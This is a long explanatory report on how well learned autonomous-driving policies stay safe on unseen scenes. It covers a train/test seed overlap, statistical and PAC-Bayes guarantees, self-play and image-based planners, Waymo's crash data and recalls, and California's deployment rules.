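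Tetteh and Fleming raised the number of scenes to 10,000 and reran the experiments, which produced the results in the table. The training set is now scenes 0 to 9999, but the test still uses scenes 0 to 19, because by their own rule 10000 mod 10000 is 0 and 10019 mod 10000 is 19. The training set therefore still contains the test scenes, although Tetteh and Fleming describe them as now unseen.

The correction did make the car less likely to have practised on those scenes. Suppose training consists of 2,000 drives (an invented figure), each in a randomly chosen scene. With 100 scenes, the car drives each one about 20 times, but with 10,000, any particular scene has only an 18% chance of coming up. Most of the test scenes were therefore probably new to the policy, though this wasn't guaranteed.

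The correction also made the training set a hundred times larger, so the difference between the methods at the medium level may have appeared because of the wider training or by chance, rather than because the test was fairer.

The rule may not even belong to MetaDrive itself. Horizon Robotics' *Source code for alf.environments.suite_metadrive* (2021), a program that connects an older version of the simulator to a training library, notes that MetaDrive accepts only seeds within a range set in advance. The connecting program then applies the remainder rule to force any seed into that range. A tutorial, MetaDrive's *Build New Env*, uses the same trick to choose among three example maps. The fault can thus enter through any code that converts seeds into scenes, and an experimenter can check for it in three ways:

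1. Give the test its own range. MetaDrive's settings include a first seed and a number of scenes, so a test range that starts at 10000 and contains 20 scenes can't overlap with training scenes 0 to 99.
2. Record the scene number that the simulator reports for each drive, in training and in the test, and confirm that no number appears in both lists.
3. Load two seeds that differ by exactly the number of training scenes, such as 10000 and 10100. If the same road appears twice, the remainder rule is at work.

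### Which method narrows the gap

None of the three studies tabulates the cost of the finished policy when it drives alone on its training scenes, which is needed to calculate the gap directly. EGPO's cost in training was close to zero, but the guardian could intervene then. The difference between that and the test cost of 0.56 therefore includes the effects of both new roads and losing the guardian.

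EGPO's gap between training and test cost is at most 0.56, because the training cost can't be negative. In the MetaDrive experiments, SAC with the Lagrangian method kept its cost within a limit of 1 in training and averaged 1.90 in the test, a gap of at least 0.90. EGPO therefore seems to narrow the gap as well as lower the test cost, although the two figures come from separate experiments.

The crash forecast seems to lower cost about equally on familiar and unfamiliar data, at least in the Waymo tests, but only with some training methods. Because of the seed error, the CLIP policies were accidentally tested on training scenes, where their catastrophe rate was about 40%, no better than on the later test scenes. The policies were dangerous on both sets of scenes, so there was little gap to close.

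The source of the extra information may explain the difference. The forecast reuses the car's own experience. CLIP adds outside knowledge, but its score hardly changes with the level of danger. EGPO's expert had already learned to drive before the learner started, so it could pass on habits that the learner's own 200,000 steps would not have taught it. The test scenes were unfamiliar to the expert too, and it still averaged 1.26 collisions per drive on them.

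## What can be guaranteed from a finite number of scenes

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO on 50 new scenes. A car that crashes in 5% of scenes would complete 50 of them without crashing about one time in thirteen, so even a test with no crashes would not have ruled out a fairly dangerous car. A guarantee gives the highest crash rate that is compatible with the evidence at a stated level of confidence.

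### Testing a finished policy on fresh scenes

Suppose a finished policy crashes in a fraction p of all the scenes a generator can produce. It gets through n independently drawn scenes without a crash with probability (1 − p)^n, the same expression that gave the chance of a hazard being absent from a training set. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This value is a 95% upper bound on the crash rate, because if the true rate were higher, a run with no crashes would have less than a 5% chance. The last column of the table converts the bound for nine-second scenes, like those from Waymo.

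| Clean test scenes | Upper bound on crash rate | For nine-second scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | one crash every 2.6 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | one crash every 50 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | one crash every 8 hours |

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 13.9% on the failure rate after 20 trials without a failure. Tetteh and Fleming tested each of their policies on 20 scenes.

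One crash in 1,000 scenes raises the bound on the crash rate from 0.30% to 0.47%, and getting back to 0.30% takes about 580 more scenes without a crash. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound, to decide whether to accept a policy whose inner workings the buyer can't inspect. It counts an episode as a failure if the cost exceeds the limit or the policy doesn't complete the task, so a policy can't pass by keeping the car parked.

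The n scenes also have to be independent. Drives through the same scene tend to succeed or fail together, so ten drives through each of 100 scenes give less evidence than 1,000 drives through different scenes. If the seed fixes the traffic and the policy doesn't act randomly, the repeats add nothing, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs for a different guarantee, on the share of new tasks in which the policy's average performance reaches a chosen level. One of the paper's tests used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each, at 99% confidence. With those settings, the formula can certify at most about 93% of new tasks, even if the policy passes every sampled one.

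A crash-free record on training scenes gives no such bound, because training adjusts the policy to do well on those scenes. Selecting a policy by its results can also make the bound invalid, even without further training. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 policies that each crash in 10% of scenes, independently. Each has a 0.5% chance of completing a given set of 50 scenes without a crash, so about five will probably do so. If the engineer keeps one of the five and applies the rule, the bound is 5.8%, although the true rate is 10%. The same error arises when researchers choose training settings by their test results.

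### A bound from the training scenes

New scenes are easy to generate, but recorded ones are scarce, and setting thousands aside seems wasteful. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) describe a method in *PAC-Bayes Control*, first presented in 2018, for deriving a guarantee from the training scenes themselves. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

The method uses a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. The designer chooses a first distribution, P₀, before seeing any training scenes. Training turns it into a second distribution, P, and the robot draws a policy at random from P whenever it drives. With probability at least 1 − δ,

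C_new ≤ C_train + √( [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)] / 2N )

The symbols have these meanings:

- C_new is the expected cost in a new scene, averaged over the policies in P.
- C_train is the average cost of the same policies in the training scenes.
- N is the number of training scenes.
- δ is the accepted risk that the bound is false because the training set happened to be unrepresentative.
- KL(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if P equals P₀ and grows as training moves P away from it.

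The divergence accounts for the kind of selection that misled the engineer. If P₀ gives 1,000 policies equal weight and training selects one, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If the designer's initial guess, P₀, is closer to the result of training, the divergence is smaller and the bound is tighter, but the bound is valid even if the guess was poor.

Cost must lie between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is to count a drive as 1 if it includes any crash and 0 otherwise. With a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.01, the term added to the training cost is about 0.25 for 100 scenes, 0.08 for 1,000 and 0.03 for 10,000. To use MetaDrive's collision counts, an experimenter could cap them at 10 and divide by 10. With 1,000 scenes, the added term would then equal 0.8 collisions per drive, so certifying a limit of 1 collision per drive would require a training average below about 0.2.

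For 1,000 fresh scenes, Hoeffding's inequality gives an added term of √(ln(1/δ)/2N), which is about 0.05. Reusing the training scenes raises it to 0.08, which seems a modest increase, but the size of the increase depends on the divergence. If training moved a large network so far that the divergence reached 5,000, the added term would be 0.5 even with 10,000 scenes, making the guarantee useless for safety.

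The square-root formula is also unnecessarily loose when crashes are rare. Majumdar and colleagues calculate their final guarantees with a tighter version. For a policy with no crashes on its 10,000 training scenes and a divergence of 5, it bounds the crash rate on new scenes at about 0.15% instead of 2.7%.

### The bound and the measured collision rate

Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that crosses a room at 2.5 metres per second. Each room contained 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The robot measured distances along 20 rays and used a simple formula to steer away from whatever was close. Training could choose among 50 settings of this formula, all equally likely at the start. A drive cost 1 if the robot hit something within five seconds. With δ = 0.01, they compared the guarantee with the collision rate in 100,000 other rooms:

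| Training rooms | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Measured collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bound held in every row, and with 10,000 rooms it was close to the measured rate. More rooms tightened the guarantee but hardly made the robot safer, because fifty simple controllers allow little overfitting and the divergence can't exceed ln 50, or about 3.9. The robot still hit something in one room out of twelve, so a tight guarantee doesn't mean the robot drives safely.

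The guarantees were looser for more flexible policies. With ten freely adjustable steering weights, training in 100 rooms guaranteed a collision rate of at most 22.4%, while the measured rate was 7.5%. A robot arm controlled by a neural network and trained on 2,000 objects had a guaranteed success rate of at least 70.6% and succeeded on 82.0% of new objects. The same network trained only to minimise its training cost succeeded on 78.0% and had no guarantee.

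Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone around real obstacles, although its distance sensor was simulated from motion-capture data. Using 1,000 simulated environments, they had guaranteed a success rate of at least 88.6%. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with the guarantee. But 20 flights are too few to confirm it, because this result is also compatible with a true failure rate as high as 28%.

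A manufacturer would probably prefer one fixed policy to a policy drawn at random for every trip. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the bound that covers a single policy, drawn once after training, and measures divergence slightly differently. For a divergence value of 5 and 1,000 scenes, the added term is 0.11 instead of 0.08.

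### Newer guarantees

PAC-Bayes bounds normally require independent data, but the steps of a drive depend on one another. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each whole scene as one data point. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) instead accounts for the dependence by including the mixing time in the bound. The mixing time is roughly the number of steps before the starting situation stops mattering. The added term grows with the square root of the mixing time and shrinks with the square root of the number of recorded drives.

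The theorem assumes bounded rewards and a finite mixing time. It gives a lower limit on the expected total reward in new drives through the same environment, which for a car trained on ten roads means more drives on those ten roads. Zitouni and colleagues distinguish this guarantee from safety in the sense of avoiding obstacles. They computed it while training four simulated walking and running robots. It became tighter as training went on, and the robots earned rewards comparable to those from ordinary SAC. The mixing time has to be estimated, and an estimate that is too low makes the guarantee stronger than is justified.

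*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (January 2026) covers a policy that keeps learning in a new task. In simulation, the method learns high-reward policies for different tasks and one cautious policy that satisfies the constraint in all of them. In the new task, it starts with only the cautious policy. It then uses a promising high-reward policy in a growing share of episodes, and drops that policy if the results don't match the predictions from training.

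The proof assumes that the new task comes from the same distribution as the training tasks and that some policy satisfies the constraint in every possible task with some margin. Under these assumptions, every mixture used while learning satisfies the constraint with high probability. The paper also proves that, in the hardest cases, no method can learn from substantially fewer samples.

The constraint again limits only an average. At the start of each episode, the method randomly picks either the cautious policy or the promising one and uses it throughout. If the cautious policy averages 0.2 crashes, the promising one averages 5, and the limit is 1, the method can use the promising policy on one drive in six. With the constants in the proof, 95% confidence also requires sampling more than ten million tasks in simulation, a hundred times the largest training set in the GPUDrive experiments.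 The paper's experiment used a 7×7 gridworld.

A shield restricts which actions the policy may take, so it works more like the blocker from the lava experiments. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues construct a shield without knowing the exact probabilities of each action's possible outcomes. They try every action many times in every state and calculate an interval for each probability. The shield then assumes the worst values within those intervals.

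Suppose that braking from a certain distance led to a collision in 10 of 1,000 trials. The estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If the acceptable risk is 1.5%, a shield that trusts the estimate allows the car to get into that position, while a robust shield doesn't. (The real intervals are wider, because they all have to be correct at once.)

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy obeying the shield keeps the probability of an unsafe event below the chosen threshold during and after learning, and that the shield becomes no more restrictive than necessary as samples accumulate. These results require a finite description of everything relevant to safety, and knowledge of either which transitions are possible or how rare the rarest one can be. The first requirement would be hard to meet in driving. Dividing five quantities, such as speed and distance,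 into ten bands each gives 100,000 states, and trying each of nine actions 1,000 times in every state would take 900 million trials.

In tests on small games and a media-streaming task, robust shields met the safety threshold, while shields based on plain estimates often missed it when there were few samples. But each policy's safety rate was measured over only 15 episodes, and even 15 episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 18%. The proof is therefore much stronger evidence than the experiment.

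### When new scenes come from a different distribution

All of these guarantees assume that the future resembles the data in some precise sense. The tests on fresh scenes and PAC-Bayes control both require new scenes to come from the same distribution as the old ones. The driving experiments show that this assumption can easily fail. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues' self-play policy had a 1.0% collision rate among copies of itself, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.2%. In replayed traffic, its collision rate was 2.7%, which is above that bound.

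A bound can tighten without the car driving any better. In MetaDrive, training on more generated maps didn't help policies on recorded roads. If Li and colleagues had calculated a PAC-Bayes bound, it would probably have tightened as maps were added, because it would have applied only to generated maps.

Majumdar and colleagues extended their bound to new distributions of scenes whose divergence from the old one is at most a known number B. They tested this by increasing the cylinders' average radius by 11 centimetres, which corresponds to a B of 0.082. With 1,000 training rooms, the guaranteed maximum collision rate was 23.8%, and the measured rate in the new rooms was 8.0%.

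The guarantee is loose because it must hold for the worst shift of that size, in which the scenes that become more common are exactly those where the policy crashes. By the same formula, a shift with a B of 0.082 could raise a crash rate of 0.1% to as much as 3.2%. B is only easy to calculate when the designer controls both distributions. If the new roads contain anything that the old distribution could never produce, B is infinite and there is no guarantee.

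The newer methods tolerate different kinds of change. Zitouni and colleagues' bound doesn't cover a changed environment. The shield remains valid as long as the true probabilities stay within its intervals, whatever the distribution of scenes. More data narrows the intervals, which makes the shield less restrictive but also less tolerant of change. For example, lower tyre grip could easily push the probability of a collision after braking outside its interval.

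In constrained meta-learning, the cautious policy stays safe in any task that is close enough to one of the sampled tasks. But the proof uses a strict measure of closeness. If the physics is deterministic, two tasks that differ only slightly in friction count as completely different, because the car moves to a slightly different position in each.

Farid and colleagues use the guarantee to detect harder scenes. If the average cost in new scenes exceeds the bound by more than chance would explain, those scenes probably come from a harder distribution than the training scenes. The method limits the rate of false alarms and ignores changes that don't affect performance, such as different lighting for a robot that copes with it. In tests with a drone in wind and among denser obstacles, it detected the change within a handful of trials. For a car, the cost can measure how close the vehicle came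 to an obstacle, so the method can raise an alarm without a crash.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) gives policies that imitate an expert a guarantee that holds under any change in the dynamics, by letting them stop when the situation no longer fits their training. Its main theorem doesn't limit how often they stop in the new environment, so a car could satisfy the guarantee by stopping on every drive.

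## What the findings imply for deploying end-to-end driving controllers

The crash rates in these experiments don't carry over directly to cars on public roads. The policies received the positions of nearby objects from the simulator, but in a deployed car these have to be estimated from cameras and other sensors. The simulated policies were also small and trained by reinforcement learning, whereas most end-to-end models are trained to imitate recorded human driving. A manufacturer can also put a safety layer between the policy and the car's controls.

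Some of these differences make new roads harder for a policy, and others make them easier. Cameras add ways to fail in an unfamiliar place. Recordings of human driving give a policy sensible habits from the start but contain few examples of recovering from a mistake.

### From simulated boxes to camera images

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (June 2026), by Luke Rowe and colleagues, brings self-play to policies that drive from images. Self-play takes billions of steps, which is too many for a large image network. Rowe and colleagues therefore divided the training into three stages:

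1. A small teacher network with 2.7 million weights learns by self-play from lists of objects, much as Gigaflow did. It trains for 25 billion steps in 335,000 twenty-second scenes from nuPlan.
2. A larger student network learns to drive from images. Copies of it control every vehicle in Gigapixel, a simulator that draws vehicles as boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as spheres. From each situation the students get into, the teacher drives on in a parallel copy of the simulator, and its path becomes the correct answer for the student.
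3. The student adapts to real images. The researchers paired camera photographs with Gigapixel drawings of the same moments. They froze the part of the network that plans and retrained only the part that processes images, so that a photograph would produce nearly the same internal signals as its drawing.

The second stage is a form of DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which an expert supplies the right action for situations the learner reaches by itself. Recordings of good drivers rarely show a car drifting towards the kerb, so a network trained only to copy them has few examples of steering back.

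The test was HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real scenes as photorealistic images and scores each drive out of 100. These are the scores for one planner, DrivoR, after three kinds of training:

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving | 73.3 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Human driving and simulated recoveries | 64.8 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 25.8 | 38.1 |
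| Self-play | 67.4 | 51.9 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 38.5 |

Self-play gave the best overall score without any human paths to copy, but its advantage comes almost entirely from the medium scenes. The overall score evidently weights the four levels differently. With equal weights, human driving would score 39.8 and self-play 40.0.

In the extreme scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a collision, the planner trained on human driving did better. Rowe and colleagues found that it tends to go fast, which lets it outrun the attackers, while the self-play planner gives way to them and often gets stuck. When the planners did collide, their average speed was 5.27 metres per second (about 19 km/h) after training on human driving and 1.95 metres per second (about 7 km/h) after self-play. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so the faster collisions carry about seven times as much. These figures don't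 show how often each planner collides, but a safety engineer might reasonably prefer the self-play planner despite its lower score.

Planners still perform poorly in the hard scenes. The self-play planner completed only a third of its route in them, and the best score there of any planner in the comparison was 20.6.

In Gigapixel, a simpler student's score on 1,000 held-out scenes rose steadily with more training, while a version trained purely by imitation stopped improving at about 100 million steps. The experiment varied the amount of driving but not the number of scenes.

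The adaptation to photographs was delicate. The simpler student scored 33.2 on HUGSIM after the full procedure, but only 18.5 when the researchers dropped the requirement that the internal signals match. The same network trained on human driving scored 20.7, so a fault in perception alone can cancel everything that self-play added.

### Towns and cities left out of training

Another way to test generalisation is to leave a whole town out of training. Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a SAC policy in one CARLA town at night, in heavy rain and fog. Their method reduces random exploration when observations are ambiguous or when the networks that estimate the value of actions give different results. In a second town, with no further training, the car succeeded on every drive without a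 collision. In a third, after the policy was adapted to that town, the car succeeded on 85.0% of drives, with 0.005 collisions per kilometre.

These numbers are encouraging but hard to rely on. The car succeeded on only 91.2% of drives in its training town, so the second town was probably easier. In the third town, collisions, road departures and timeouts add up to 0.009 per kilometre. If every failed drive included at least one of these, the average drive must have been at least about 17 kilometres, which is long for a small simulated town. The driving scores, 94.6 in one new town and 214.3 in the other, are evidently on different scales.

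Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a policy to imitate recorded drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated scenes from Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The policy reached its goal 42% of the time. They then continued its training with NOMAD, a method that needs only the new city's lane map, speed limits and traffic density. NOMAD places vehicles and goals on the map and trains the policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing too far from the behaviour it learned from the Boston data.

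| Result in Singapore | Boston policy | After self-play on the Singapore map |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to reach the goal | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Failed and left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Failed and collided | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% |

(Some failed drives included both a collision and a departure from the road.)

Extra self-play in Boston helped much less in Singapore. This agrees with the earlier finding that more generated maps didn't help on recorded roads. In both cases, the policy had to be trained on the roads it would drive on.

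Collisions still occur roughly once every 21 minutes. In the main test, copies of the policy drove all the moving vehicles. Wang and colleagues say their results don't show that the policy is ready for deployment, partly because lane maps don't capture local driving customs.

### A safety layer for a finished policy

A manufacturer may prefer to leave a trained policy alone and correct it only when necessary. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, do this by changing the action in situation s to

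π(s) + g(s) δ(s)

where π(s) is the original action, δ(s) is a learned correction, and g(s) is a switch. The switch stays at 0 as long as the policy would remain safe on its own. It changes to 1 if the policy would eventually crash but a correction could still bring the car back to a situation that the policy can handle.

If a car is approaching a stationary queue and the policy would brake too late, the layer starts to brake while there is still room to stop, then returns control to the policy.

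The layer reduced safety incidents by 48% across 1,708 simulated nuPlan scenes. The proof of safety assumes that the layer identifies recoverable situations without error. In practice, neural networks estimate which situations are recoverable, and these estimates can also be wrong in unfamiliar situations. Such a layer is therefore worth having, but it doesn't replace testing on new roads.

### Waymo's record on public roads

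Waymo runs taxis without a human driver in several American cities. By the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million kilometres), according to the safety data that Waymo publishes. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
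| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, whereas they would have had about 58 at the human rate. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports that federal rules require and counted crashes regardless of fault. The analysis builds on a journal article, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. The human rates exclude freeways.

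This record is strong evidence that an automated system can be safer than human drivers where it operates. It is weaker evidence about any single learned policy, because it reflects a whole operation, including maps, remote assistants and limits on where the cars may go. The result is also very different from that of the self-play policy, which crashed about once every 30 minutes in simulation.

When a controller is first deployed in a new city, there is little evidence of its safety there. Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crash in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers have 0.22 per million miles. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.35, which is higher than the human rate. In Los Angeles, 67.1 million miles without such a crash lower the bound to about 0.04. Crashes causing any injury are more frequent, so a difference can be detected after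 fewer miles. In Atlanta, their rates per million miles were 0.81 for Waymo and 6.44 for human drivers.

Waymo runs closed-course trials and then tests on public roads in phases before it opens in a new city, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). California also requires permission from two agencies. When the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) expanded Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, the company still needed approval from the state's utilities commission to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*.

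### Closed lanes, school buses and flooded roads

Waymo's cars have a low crash rate but have still made repeated mistakes in particular situations. On six occasions in April 2026, its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

Waymo described these events to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). It attributed them to the software putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Neither cause is the same as a shortage of training scenes, which Waymo didn't mention in the report.

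Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated the software in 3,871 cars and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. California barred Waymo from its freeways six days later. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company, which had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, then stopped it nationwide.

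Waymo issued a new recall after its robotaxis entered closed lanes 11 times. It still had no final fix at the end of November, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Crash statistics would therefore not include these incidents.

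Waymo's cars had a similar problem with school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company told NHTSA that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus with flashing lights and then drove on before the bus had finished its stop. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on 17 November 2025 and believed its cars now handled buses better than human drivers did.

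A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

It isn't clear how Waymo tested either fix, so these cases don't show that Waymo overfitted the fixes to the incidents that prompted them. Still, the cases are a good reason to test a fix on construction zones and bus stops that the engineers did not use to develop it.

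Some of these situations would also be hard to practise in a simulator such as Gigapixel. Its boxes, strips and spheres can represent traffic cones, but a ramp-closure sign or a bus's stop arm would need details that it doesn't draw. More self-play in the same simulator therefore can't teach a policy to respond to either.

### What California requires before deployment

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises the state's current rules, which date from 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to deploy. Each test phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one. The manufacturer must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

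Driving 50,000 miles can expose a bad system, but it is too little to show that a system is as safe as a human driver. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash are compatible with a rate of up to 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's comparison. To show that its rate of serious-injury crashes is below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, a system would need to drive about 14 million miles without one. All companies with California testing permits together drove just over 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

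None of the requirements in the department's summary involves testing the software on roads or in situations that are new to it. The mileage requirement, as the summary describes it, measures how far the car has driven, not how varied the driving was. Assessing how a car will cope with unfamiliar conditions is therefore left mostly to the safety case, which the manufacturer writes.

The rules address unexpected situations more after deployment than before it. Companies must report system failures, hard braking and vehicles that become stuck. The department can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or permitted weather. Emergency officials can also close an area to automated vehicles, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars out. This is sensible because it doesn't depend on the car recognising the emergency.

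### What developers should measure and publish

A developer should report the finished policy's cost on scenes it has never trained on, along with its cost on the training scenes, the share of drives it completes and the number of independent test scenes. Impact speed would also be useful, since DrivoR's two versions differed more in how hard they hit things than in their overall scores.

Developers should test a controller in places that are entirely absent from its training data. If they split recordings from one city at random, the same junctions may appear in both the training and test sets, and the result is a poor guide to performance in another city. The Boston policy's 42% success rate in Singapore shows how much performance can differ between cities.

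Developers also need to test policies among drivers they didn't train with, because self-play policies crashed more often among drivers that weren't copies of themselves. The most demanding test would leave a whole kind of event out of training. For example, a developer could remove every construction zone from the training data and then see whether the car slows down, stops or drives in. It would be acceptable for the car not to get past the roadworks, as long as it didn't drive into them at speed.

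Developers should also publish how safety violations fall as they add training scenes, since a result from one number of scenes can't show whether more would help. In the 2026 self-play experiments by Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, collisions with replayed traffic in busy scenes fell from 12.2% with 1,000 training scenes to 8.7% with 50,000. If that trend continued, halving the rate again would take about 3,000 times as many scenes, or 150 million. This extrapolation is rough because it uses only two points, but it suggests that developers should next try different scenes or different drivers instead of adding more scenes of the same kind.

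A deployed car should drive only in conditions that its tests covered. Waymo took this approach after finding that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads, a fault it reported in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, according to a letter from NHTSA.

Ensemble disagreement alone is too unreliable to serve as a warning, so limits of this kind work best when someone can check them from outside the car, using weather forecasts or lists of planned road closures.

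After release, the developer should count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes. Entries into closed lanes, illegal passes of school buses and hard braking all happen more often than serious injuries, so counting them allows the developer to find a problem sooner. If their rate is higher than expected from the held-out tests, the tests probably left out something about the real roads. The developer should keep counting after a fix, and ideally set a threshold in advance at which the cars stop driving in situations where the behaviour occurs.

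### Whether more data will be enough

There is a good case that scale is closing the safety gap between seen and unseen scenes. Self-play on 10,000 recorded scenes nearly closed it in simulation, and Rowe and colleagues' student policy was still improving with further training. NOMAD adapted a policy to a new city in 72 hours on one graphics processor, without recordings of human driving there. Waymo's injury rates are well below those of human drivers in all five cities for which it publishes them.

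The opposing argument is that the remaining failures come from situations too rare for ordinary data to cover, and scores in HUGSIM's hard scenes are still poor. The closed lanes also suggest that the software can recognise a hazard and still fail because it ranks another hazard above it.

Both arguments seem right, but about different quantities. Scale has greatly reduced the average crash rate, and there is little reason to expect that to stop. It has reduced crashes less in particular unusual situations, which a larger fleet meets more often. For example, if a situation comes up once in a million miles and 4,000 cars each drive 100 miles a day (invented figures), the fleet will meet it every two or three days, which provides new training data but also more chances to fail.

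The cars in a fleet also run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads a row of cones misdirects only one car. On 18 May, for example, seven Waymo cars drove into closed lanes.
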